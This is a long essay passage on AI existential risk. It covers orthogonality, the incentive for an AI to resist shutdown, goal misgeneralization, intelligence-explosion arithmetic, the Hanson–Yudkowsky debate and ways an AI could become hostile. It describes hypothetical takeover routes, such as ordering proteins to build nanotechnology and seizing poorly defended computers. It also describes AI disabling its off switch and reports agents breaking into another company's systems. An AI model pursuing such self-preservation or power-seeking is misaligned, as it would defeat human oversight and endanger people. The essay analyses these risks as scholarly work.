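Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for catastrophe fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is plausible for *general* intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it, and the second for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has supplied. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, so the premises are about different things and the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

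To test whether both premises could use the same meaning, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, the program realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why its insights should stop there. A program that considers only the board is no threat to humanity. One that can also think about banks and off switches should be able to think about its goal.

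Häggström replies that the program could consider all of this. It would understand that killing everyone breaks one of the Ten Commandments. But to decide whether that matters, it needs some standard, and the only standard it has is how many games of Go it will win. Reflection might even change an AI's goal in unusual circumstances. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that falls into the hands of a stronger AI devoted to preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the same goal, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

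He admits that this reasoning is slightly circular because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order were true, a superintelligence couldn't keep one.

Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, and their critics need to explain why a superintelligence would be different. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, though hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. A better explanation is that people have many conflicting goals, and when they reflect they mostly use some to judge the others. A superintelligence with a similar mix of goals might revise them a good deal. The result would depend on which goals it started with, and reflection could as easily make it less kind as more kind.

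Müller and Cannon show that orthogonality and loss of control are not enough to prove a risk. The proof also needs an argument that the system's reflection won't save people, though Müller and Cannon don't show that it would. They also say that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people design or use it badly, and that they may have made a mistake.

### The amoral reasoner

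Philosophers would call a professor of ethics an *amoralist* if she wrote excellent papers and gave wise advice but felt no motivation to do what she said people ought to do. Bromwich (2013) reports that externalists cite everyday cases, including psychopaths and people with depression, as proof that someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it.

Internalists usually answer that the professor isn't really making moral judgements, and that when she calls an act "wrong", she means something like "what other people call wrong". The philosopher R. M. Hare described this as using the word in inverted commas.

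Dung replies by imagining a superintelligence in the professor's place. It explains flawlessly why killing is wrong, and then it turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that its explanation was not a sincere moral judgement. The machine would be just as dangerous, because internalism is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements and doesn't limit what a machine can do.

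This defeats the claim that a superintelligence must be good. It leaves Railton's suggestion standing, because that is about how minds happen to learn.

A superintelligence might also treat people well because it benefits from doing so. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider this one of three routes from intelligence to benevolence, and judge each insufficient or unlikely unless somebody designs the system for it. Readers of Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, debated the same possibility on the forum LessWrong. One appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

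Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can make 100 circuit boards or 50 cables in an hour, and a person can make one board or two cables. If the person makes two cables, the AI saves 2.4 minutes, enough time to make four boards. It could give the person two boards for the cables, and both would gain. But other readers pointed out that an AI could replace the person, which human trading partners usually can't do. Trade therefore protects people only while they are worth more to the AI than whatever it could build in their place. For example, if the land and energy that keep one person alive could run a machine that makes ten boards an hour, the AI would do better by replacing the person.

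Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, with the idea of picturing a system's final goal as a point that may move as the system reflects. If intelligence brings morality, systems that begin with very different goals should converge on the same one, whereas they could end up with almost any goal if orthogonality is right. In principle, researchers could test this by giving several systems different objectives, making each more capable, and watching whether they all become more decent when nothing in their training rewards it. Agreement among today's language models would be weak evidence that intelligence brings morality, because they have all learned from much the same text. A system that passed every ethics exam and still harmed people for a small gain would be strong evidence against it.

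### No urge to rule

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human brains combine reasoning with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is a competition. A designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

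The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They also doubt that intelligence and dominance go together even in animals. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

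This is a convincing answer to *Terminator*, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom say much the same about resentment. But it is hard to reconcile with the hope that intelligence brings morality. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Someone who accepts that can't count on intelligence to correct a bad goal.

The best reply is that a system doesn't need a drive to dominate in order to seek power, if power helps it do its task. Müller and Cannon quote Stuart Russell's remark that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so nobody has to build in a wish to survive. Suppose a robot gets one point for delivering a cup of coffee, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch is worth 0.01 points to it, so a penalty of 0.02 points for touching the switch is enough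 to stop it. If the robot instead expects to deliver 1,000 cups, and would lose them all in a shutdown, disabling the switch is worth 10 points and the same penalty is far too small. The robot's goal is the same, but it has more to lose. Its designers could set a much larger penalty, but they would need some idea of how much the system could gain by breaking the rule, which is hard to estimate for a system that plans better than they do.

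The premise about evolution is also less convincing than it used to be. Language models never went through natural selection, but they could pick up ambition and a wish to survive from human writing, just as they could pick up grudges.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook when he wrote that article, and he thought the debate was premature. He said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous and reasonably intelligent system, people were "arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots*, 2019). He now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He remains calm about that prospect, and the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather'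 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, sums up his view.

The reasons LeCun gives most often have changed, though. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). That is a prediction about which technology will succeed, not about what goals it will have. LeCun wants to build systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan a sequence of actions leading to a target state that a user specifies. Such a system is much closer than a language model to the single-minded planner that Omohundro and Bostrom described, so if LeCun is right about the technology, their argument may apply better than it does now.

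LeCun has also commented on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he thinks that the agents did what their designers had built them to do, and that the fault lay in a badly isolated test environment. He may be right, but his explanation supports the reply to his 2019 article more than the article itself. If agents can attack another company's computers while doing their job, they can be dangerous without an urge to dominate.

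An experiment could distinguish an urge to survive from a practical reason to survive by varying how a shutdown would affect a system's task. If the system resists being switched off while its task is unfinished, but stops resisting once it is told that another system will finish the task, then it has no survival instinct, as Zador and LeCun say, but it is dangerous for the reason Russell gives. If it accepted a shutdown that ruined its task, although nobody had trained it to, that would support Zador and LeCun. If it resisted with no task at stake, it would have something like the instinct they thought a machine would lack.

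### Nobody picks a mind at random

Ben Goertzel, who had served as the Singularity Institute's director of research, accepted in a 2010 post that advanced AI might threaten human existence. But he rejected the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI will probably destroy humanity unless somebody has proved its design to be Friendly. Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject without finding a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself. In his version, an AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly and become superhuman. Nearly all possible designs for such a system would fit badly with human values, which are complex and fragile, so this one probably would too. Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises, but he disagreed with them.

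One of his objections was that people who build an AI don't choose its design at random. This objection is now common enough that *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists it among the objections to worrying about AI. It's a good objection to the counting argument. Most possible arrangements of steel and concrete would collapse under a lorry, but we can infer very little from this about bridges, because engineers design them to carry traffic.

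Bryan Caplan took a similar view in 2016, when he responded to four statements that Yudkowsky put to him. He fully agreed with the one about instrumental convergence. He disagreed that AI was likely to gain ability very rapidly, and said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, in ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up. Caplan objected mainly to the conclusion. He thought it was flimsy to worry because AIs are not "automatically nice", since no creature is, including humans.

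Caplan said Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose. He found this prospect no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A greater role for AI even made him a little less worried, because human error and passion have played such a part in nuclear politics.

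A reader of Caplan's blog objected that he had conceded the argument by accepting instrumental convergence. If a paperclip maximizer would kill people without hating them, somebody could build a deadly AI by accident, and no wicked government is necessary. The objection is partly right. Caplan can answer that developers will avoid giving an AI such a goal, but then he is relying on their competence. His comparison with humanity is also weaker than it looks, because people who aren't nice still need other people, and none of them is stronger than everyone else put together. A superintelligence might be free of both limits.

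Pinker has the most confidence in developers. He calls the paperclip story self-refuting, because it requires people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. In his view, engineers develop AI step by step, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", since that is what building bridges means. Russell himself is worried, however. Bridge builders can learn from centuries of collapses, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence fail. Pinker also wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence, although DeepMind and OpenAI had both made it their aim.

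### Values learned from people

Language models have made this argument stronger. A developer first trains a model to predict vast amounts of human writing. People then rate the model's answers, and, as LeCun and Manyika describe, the system adjusts its parameters to score good answers higher and bad ones lower. The resulting model has learned a great deal about what people approve of, which no one could say of the designs that worried the Singularity Institute in 2010.

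Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that this will usually be enough. Most children turn out reasonably well even though nobody can read or change their brains directly, whereas developers can read and change every number inside a model. They also think that the values most people share can't be very complicated, because children learn them within a few years. They expect a model to learn these values early in training, before it can do much harm. If they are right, Bostrom was wrong to think that human welfare would be much harder to specify than the digits of pi, because developers don't have to specify it at all.

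Good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training an agent to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, but nobody could have discovered this by watching it play while the coin was still at that end.

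The agent in the video game stayed competent but pursued the wrong thing, which differs from an ordinary breakdown. LeCun points out that developers can train a language model on the common questions, but there will always be unusual ones outside the training set, and on those a model that seemed amazingly clever may produce nonsense. Nonsense is at least easy to notice. Competent pursuit of the wrong thing would be far worse in a superintelligence. LeCun's point also makes it hard to share his confidence in fine-tuning. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). If fine-tuning leaves gaps in what a model knows, it presumably leaves gaps in its good behaviour too.

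More testing helps, but only up to a point. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, a standard statistical rule of thumb lets its developers be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. With a million uses a day, that allows up to about 300 failures a day. The calculation also holds only if the uses resemble the tests. Testing a model in more ordinary conversations can't show how it would behave if it could seize control of a power grid.

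None of this shows that training usually goes wrong. The coin was in the same place every time, whereas a language model learns from a huge variety of situations, so a wrong rule is less likely to fit them all. Dung raises another possibility that could support the optimists. Researchers can train a system to play a video game for almost any reward, but nobody knows whether they could do the same with the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would have. If a system can acquire those abilities only by learning from people, it may also acquire some of their values. Developers would still need to find out how strongly those values influence what the system does.

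Optimists and pessimists make different predictions here, and developers can check some of them. If training instils real concern for people, a model should behave decently even in unfamiliar situations, including when it has good reason to think that nobody is watching. More capable models should do this more reliably. If training instils only a habit that happened to earn good ratings, a model should sometimes skilfully pursue something that nobody wanted, and more capable models should do so in more situations. A model that misbehaves because it is confused is weak evidence for either side. It would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists if a model understood exactly what its developers wanted, could easily provide it, and did something else.

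## Could one AI gain enough power to impose its values?

A hostile AI with no more power than a person could steal and might kill, but police, armies and other machines could stop it. In the toy example, a malicious system that is too weak to seize anything shares its resources like any other system. To decide everyone's future, a malevolent AI would have to become stronger than everything that could oppose it. The usual explanation of how that could happen is an intelligence explosion.

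In his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that an AI that stopped at the level of a human genius would be not much more of a threat than a hostile human genius. He thinks stories usually feature this kind of AI because the hero has to be able to win. But he doubts that AI would advance from the level of an amoeba to that of a village idiot and then happen to stop at genius.

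### A chain reaction of improvements

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AI that improves itself, where k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

If k is below 1, the first improvement leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. The total is

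1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

This comes to 10 improvements when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99. The total has no limit when k is 1 or more, so a small change in k near 1 makes a large difference. The process stops after about 1,700 improvements at k = 0.9994 but can go on for ever at k = 1.0006.

Yudkowsky took the last figure from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December, the day after layer 57 was finished, he had the crew pull out the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3.25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006,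 it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000 over 14 doublings.

The radiation took two minutes to double, rather than far less, because a few neutrons are released late. For every 100 uranium atoms that split, about 242 neutrons come out almost immediately and 1.58 come out some ten seconds later. The late neutrons raise the average time between one splitting and the next to roughly a tenth of a second. Two minutes therefore contain about 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. Without the late neutrons, the same k would have doubled the radiation every tenth of a second.

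Yudkowsky concludes that slow research can lead to something very fast, since the physicists took years to build a pile in which events then happened at the speed of neutrons. He also concludes that steady work can have a sudden effect, since their last step was just to add one more layer of uranium.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that Fermi's team had few visible safety measures and avoided disaster because Fermi understood the physics. He knew that the reaction would run away if k rose about 0.65% above 1, so he kept k well below that level. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI.

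The comparison has weaknesses, though. Each atom that splits releases about as much energy as the last, but an AI's later improvements may be smaller than its earlier ones. If each improvement adds half as much as the one before, even an endless series adds up to only twice the first.

The length of each round matters as much as k. Suppose k is 1.0006, as in Chicago, but each round of improvements takes a month because somebody has to train a new model. The number of improvements per round would then take 1,155 months, or about 96 years, to double. An AI that had just crossed the threshold would hardly seem to change. An explosion needs either very short rounds or a k well above 1.

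*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, calls the length of a round the "generation time" and considers it a neglected part of the problem. It also concludes that growth that becomes infinite at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Suppose an AI's capability doubles in a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows a billionfold in the first four years, through 30 doublings, so the difference would hardly matter to the people living with the AI.

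### From intelligence to power

An AI could understand a great deal without controlling anything, but Yudkowsky argues that it could gain control quickly because it could think so fast. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and physics allows a brain that runs a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Human helpers would be far too slow for it, so it would look for the quickest way to get tools that work at its own speed.

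His example of such tools is nanotechnology. The AI designs proteins, orders them from laboratories by email, uses money or deception to get somebody to mix them, and uses the result to build better and better machinery, all in about a week. He presents this only as something he happened to think of. Biologists have since learned to design working proteins by computer, which earned David Baker a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Nobody has got from there to nanotechnology, but the AI he imagines would think a million times faster than a human.

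The general argument doesn't depend on this route, because an AI could also gain power by earning money, breaking into computers or persuading people to work for it. But much of this would happen at human speed, so people would have more time to notice and rivals would have more time to catch up.

### Hanson's objection

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" refers to an AI suddenly taking off. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists and that a company called UberTool wanted their money. UberTool makes tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince them that this plan had even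 a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years before almost anybody else had them. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some key idea, but argued that good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He therefore saw little reason to expect a small team of AIs to succeed where a brilliant team with a head start had failed.

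Yudkowsky replied that the difference was how directly the results fed back into whatever produced them. Engelbart's software helped his programmers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing. He thought this also explained why Engelbart hadn't taken over the world as human brains had.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the winner of a race gets ahead. Competitors stay closer together if they can copy one another's discoveries or buy from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Antitrust law can stop a company from winning too much, and companies that own shares in one another mind losing less. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller advantages. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had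 begun to leak, and he expected it to keep leaking.

Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors mattered. He added that an AI might take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs, in which case knowing how it was done wouldn't help its rivals much. He also objected to the suggestion that a dominant AI must be unfriendly.

So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies have models of similar ability, and much of the progress comes in small steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder, or about 4% each on average. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had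 contributed little, so the contest can't settle the debate, because Yudkowsky was talking about what would happen once AIs did most of the work.

How much a lead matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one company is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, its AI is about 19% more capable than its closest rival's. If capability doubles every week, three months is 13 doublings, and the leader's AI is about 8,000 times more capable. Leaks that take three months would keep the companies close at the slower rate, but wouldn't help the rival catch up at the faster one. Hanson's conclusion is most likely to hold if there is no intelligence explosion, or only a slow one.

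Leaks could help cause an explosion. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that a whole field can set off a chain reaction even when no single organisation could. For example, if each improvement at one company leads to 0.6 more there and, because the news gets out, another 0.6 at a rival, then k is 0.6 for each company by itself but 1.2 for the two together. In that case, the explosion Yudkowsky describes might happen without producing the single winner he expects.

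### Has the chain reaction started?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power for training. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They estimate that 15% more research effort eventually yields training methods about 15% more efficient, which add about one point to a model's score. If that point in turn makes AI research 15% more productive, the gain is enough to produce the next point, which corresponds to k = 1.

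They then estimated how much each point had raised engineers' productivity in practice. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than a model the company released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on how fast engineers worked. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that a newer Claude model makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration, and corresponds to a k of roughly 0.6. By the reactor formula, this feedback would not cause an explosion, but would eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast as it would be without feedback.

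This is only a little reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put k even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising. If all the gain had come in the last eight points, each would have contributed a 19% gain, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. The paper assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but it also cites an estimate of ten times. Using that figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to between 7% and 8%, so 9% would be enough. The paper describes its calculation as very rough. The data available in September 2026 are not enough to say with confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on.

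An acceleration could also fade. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham and his colleagues show that it might not if new ideas become harder to find or another input runs short. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training as a whole then becomes at most twice as efficient. Research also needs computers for experiments, and an AI can't create those by thinking alone.

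Some researchers, including Chan and colleagues, think AI may advance quickly in narrow areas first, especially those where a computer can easily check the answer. A machine could be superhuman at speeding up its own training and still be mediocre at politics or war. Taking over the world would require much broader abilities.

None of these obstacles is certain to stop it. Two of the paper's authors go through them in a note for METR (2026) and can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

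### How much AI research does AI do?

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that each engineer adds about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and that in April 2026 a Claude model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that AI that can fully build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

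OpenAI's published figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the growth is large partly because OpenAI had barely begun. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the industry, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise, from late July, began when employees got access to a new model.

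Companies that sell AI have an interest in these numbers, and outsiders can't easily check them. Most of the numbers also don't measure how much AI speeds up research. More lines of code can mean more discoveries or just longer programs, and a large bill shows only that researchers find AI worth paying for. The figure for research decisions comes closer, because choosing what to try next is a large part of research.

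People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They were slower with the tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Their estimate is also self-reported, but they have less reason to advertise Claude, and it is well below Anthropic's fourfold figure.

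Company leaders tend to make bolder claims than the economists. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that top figures in AI think the singularity has arrived, which they define as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. This definition is weak because, in terms of the reactor analogy, it requires only that k be above zero, which was true long before anyone used AI to write most of their code.

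In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly puts the chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Even if he is right, the successor might be only slightly better than the AI that built it, or take a year to train. His prediction is compatible with the view of Pachocki and his co-authors that an intelligence explosion is probably getting close but hasn't begun. On the present evidence, an explosion within a few years is a serious possibility, but there is much less evidence that one system would come out of it with no rivals.

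### A world of many AIs

If no system gets far ahead, a malevolent AI would be one power among several. The others would want the same computers and energy, so they would have their own reasons to resist it. It could still do terrible harm wherever it was strongest, as dictators do, but it couldn't impose its values on everyone.

However, having many AIs would create more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of being malicious. If there is only one, everything depends on it. Among 50 independent AIs, the chance that at least one is malicious rises to about 39%, though it would control only a small part of the world. Real AIs wouldn't be independent, because companies train them on similar text with similar methods, so a flaw in one might appear in all of them.

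An AI that resists a malicious one wouldn't necessarily protect people. In the toy example, a system with w = 0 would fight a cruel rival that tried to take its machines. But it would have no reason to object to the rival harming people, and it might sell the rival the means to do so if it gained enough from the deal. People would be safe only if some of the strong AIs cared about them, or if people kept enough power to be worth bargaining with.

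Yudkowsky's chapter describes such a world as a conflict between an "AI tribe" and a "human tribe". The AIs might win a war and wipe people out. They might also gain control of the future without a war, by dominating the economy, and use it for goals that seem worthless to us. Neither outcome requires a sudden jump in AI capability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

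The main hope in a world like this is that AIs would need contracts and courts to deal with one another, and that the same laws would protect people. The laws might do so, because an AI that saw other AIs rob people might worry that it was next. But strong powers have often kept rules among themselves and ignored everyone else. In the winter of 1884–85, the governments of Europe met in Berlin, without any African rulers, to agree on how to claim territory in Africa. None of these governments could have taken the continent alone, and they were careful about one another's rights.

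## How could an AI come to be truly hostile?

An AI with the power to impose its values would be hostile only if something gave it hostile values, which in the toy objective U = T + wH means making w negative. A person could do this deliberately, or a programming error could reverse a well-meant objective. Conflict with other agents could reward threats and spite, and competition among AI systems could favour the ruthless ones. Language models might also learn malice from human writing.

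### People who want an AI to do harm

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts the ways an AI could become dangerous by when and why they arise. The danger can arise before or after people start using the system, and the cause can be somebody's intention, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. This gives eight pathways, some of them exotic, such as an AI that astronomers extract from an alien signal. Yampolskiy thinks the film plot in which an AI becomes self-aware and rebels is probably the least likely.

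Most safety work deals with poor design, but he argues that AI made malevolent on purpose is the more important problem. He concludes that this type is the most dangerous and hardest to defend against, because a deliberate builder can include any flaw that an accident could produce. Some common reassurances also don't apply to it. Pinker, for example, trusts engineers to test a system and remove dangerous behaviour, but an engineer who wants that behaviour will keep it.

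The worst AI somebody could build on purpose is at least as bad as the worst one somebody could build by accident, but that doesn't show that anyone would build it. Yampolskiy's candidates include armies that want robot soldiers, criminals who want a machine to take the blame, and saboteurs inside a project. Most of them want something other than suffering. A robot soldier kills to win a war and has no reason to continue once the war is over, so it is only instrumentally hostile. An AI might also seem malevolent to other people when its builder would not think of it that way. Yampolskiy's examples are an AI that enforces Islamic State's version of religious law, which might seem malevolent in the West, and one that enforces liberal democracy, which might seem malevolent to Islamic State.

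In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus more on character. They write that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's greatest catastrophes, and they fear what such people could do with a sufficiently advanced AI. In its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours adds Machiavellianism and calls the four traits the "dark tetrad". Of these, only sadism means enjoying other people's pain. A narcissist wants admiration and a Machiavellian wants an advantage, and either may stop hurting people once he has it. Historians have to judge dead dictators' personalities largely from their deeds, so it is hard to say how much the personalities caused the deeds.

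Some people who are not sadists also want others to suffer. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, "we should create hell in order to punish all the sinners". However, people can easily agree with a survey statement without being willing to act on it, and a percentage from a pilot may be unreliable.

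Still, anyone who sincerely holds this view wants suffering for its own sake, because he thinks sinners deserve it.

A dictator who wants suffering has always needed other people to cause it. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, railways and factories in March 1945, his armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to obstruct the order, which obedient machines would have carried out.

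A machine whose goal is to obey a cruel owner doesn't itself hate people, and it would stop harming them if he told it to. To make a machine that does hate people, he would have to build hatred into its objective, which may be as difficult as building in love. A machine trained to make people miserable might fill the galaxy with tiny frowns, just as Hibbard's might have filled it with smiley faces. Everyone would then be dead rather than suffering. This difficulty is the best reason to doubt that someone who tried to build an AI with malice as its final goal would succeed. The argument becomes weaker as developers get better at giving an AI the goals they want, because a cruel owner could use the same techniques.

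An AI made by copying a person's brain onto a computer, called a *whole brain emulation*, could be hostile from the start, since a copy of a sadist would presumably be a sadist. Nobody can yet copy a human brain, but Yampolskiy lists copying an unvetted person among the possible design mistakes. According to EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann propose making sure that candidates for copying score low on measures of malevolence.

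### A reversed sign

A *sign error* is a mistake that reverses an objective, so that the system pursues what its makers wanted it to avoid. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes one that OpenAI researchers made while training a language model to continue stories cheerfully. People read book excerpts, each with four possible continuations, and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to give text a score, called a reward, and then trained the language model to get high rewards. They also penalized the language model for straying too far from its original way of writing. Without this penalty, a model in one test wrote things like "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

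While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. By itself, this would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model sought the worst-rated text while still writing natural English. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the beginning of the story. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

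The change could be so complete because probabilities depend exponentially on the reward. With the correct sign, training ideally multiplies the original probability of each text by e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward is reversed but the penalty still works, the multiplier is e<sup>−r/β</sup>. In an invented example, β is 1, and explicit text starts as one text in a thousand and scores 10 points less than everything else. Correct training would make explicit text about 22,000 times rarer relative to other text, while reversed training would make it about 22,000 times more common, raising it to about 96% of the model's output.

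For a system that can act in the world, the result depends on which part of its objective the bug reverses. The table uses the four toy plans and a system that gives human welfare the same weight as its task.

| Plan | Correct: T + H | Task reversed: −T + H | Both reversed: −T − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share resources | 60 | −60 | −60 |
| Take everything | 50 | −150 | −50 |
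| Hurt people | −160 | −240 | 160 |
| Plan chosen | Share | Do nothing | Hurt people |

If only the task is reversed, the machine is useless but harmless. If both parts are reversed, it has final malice.

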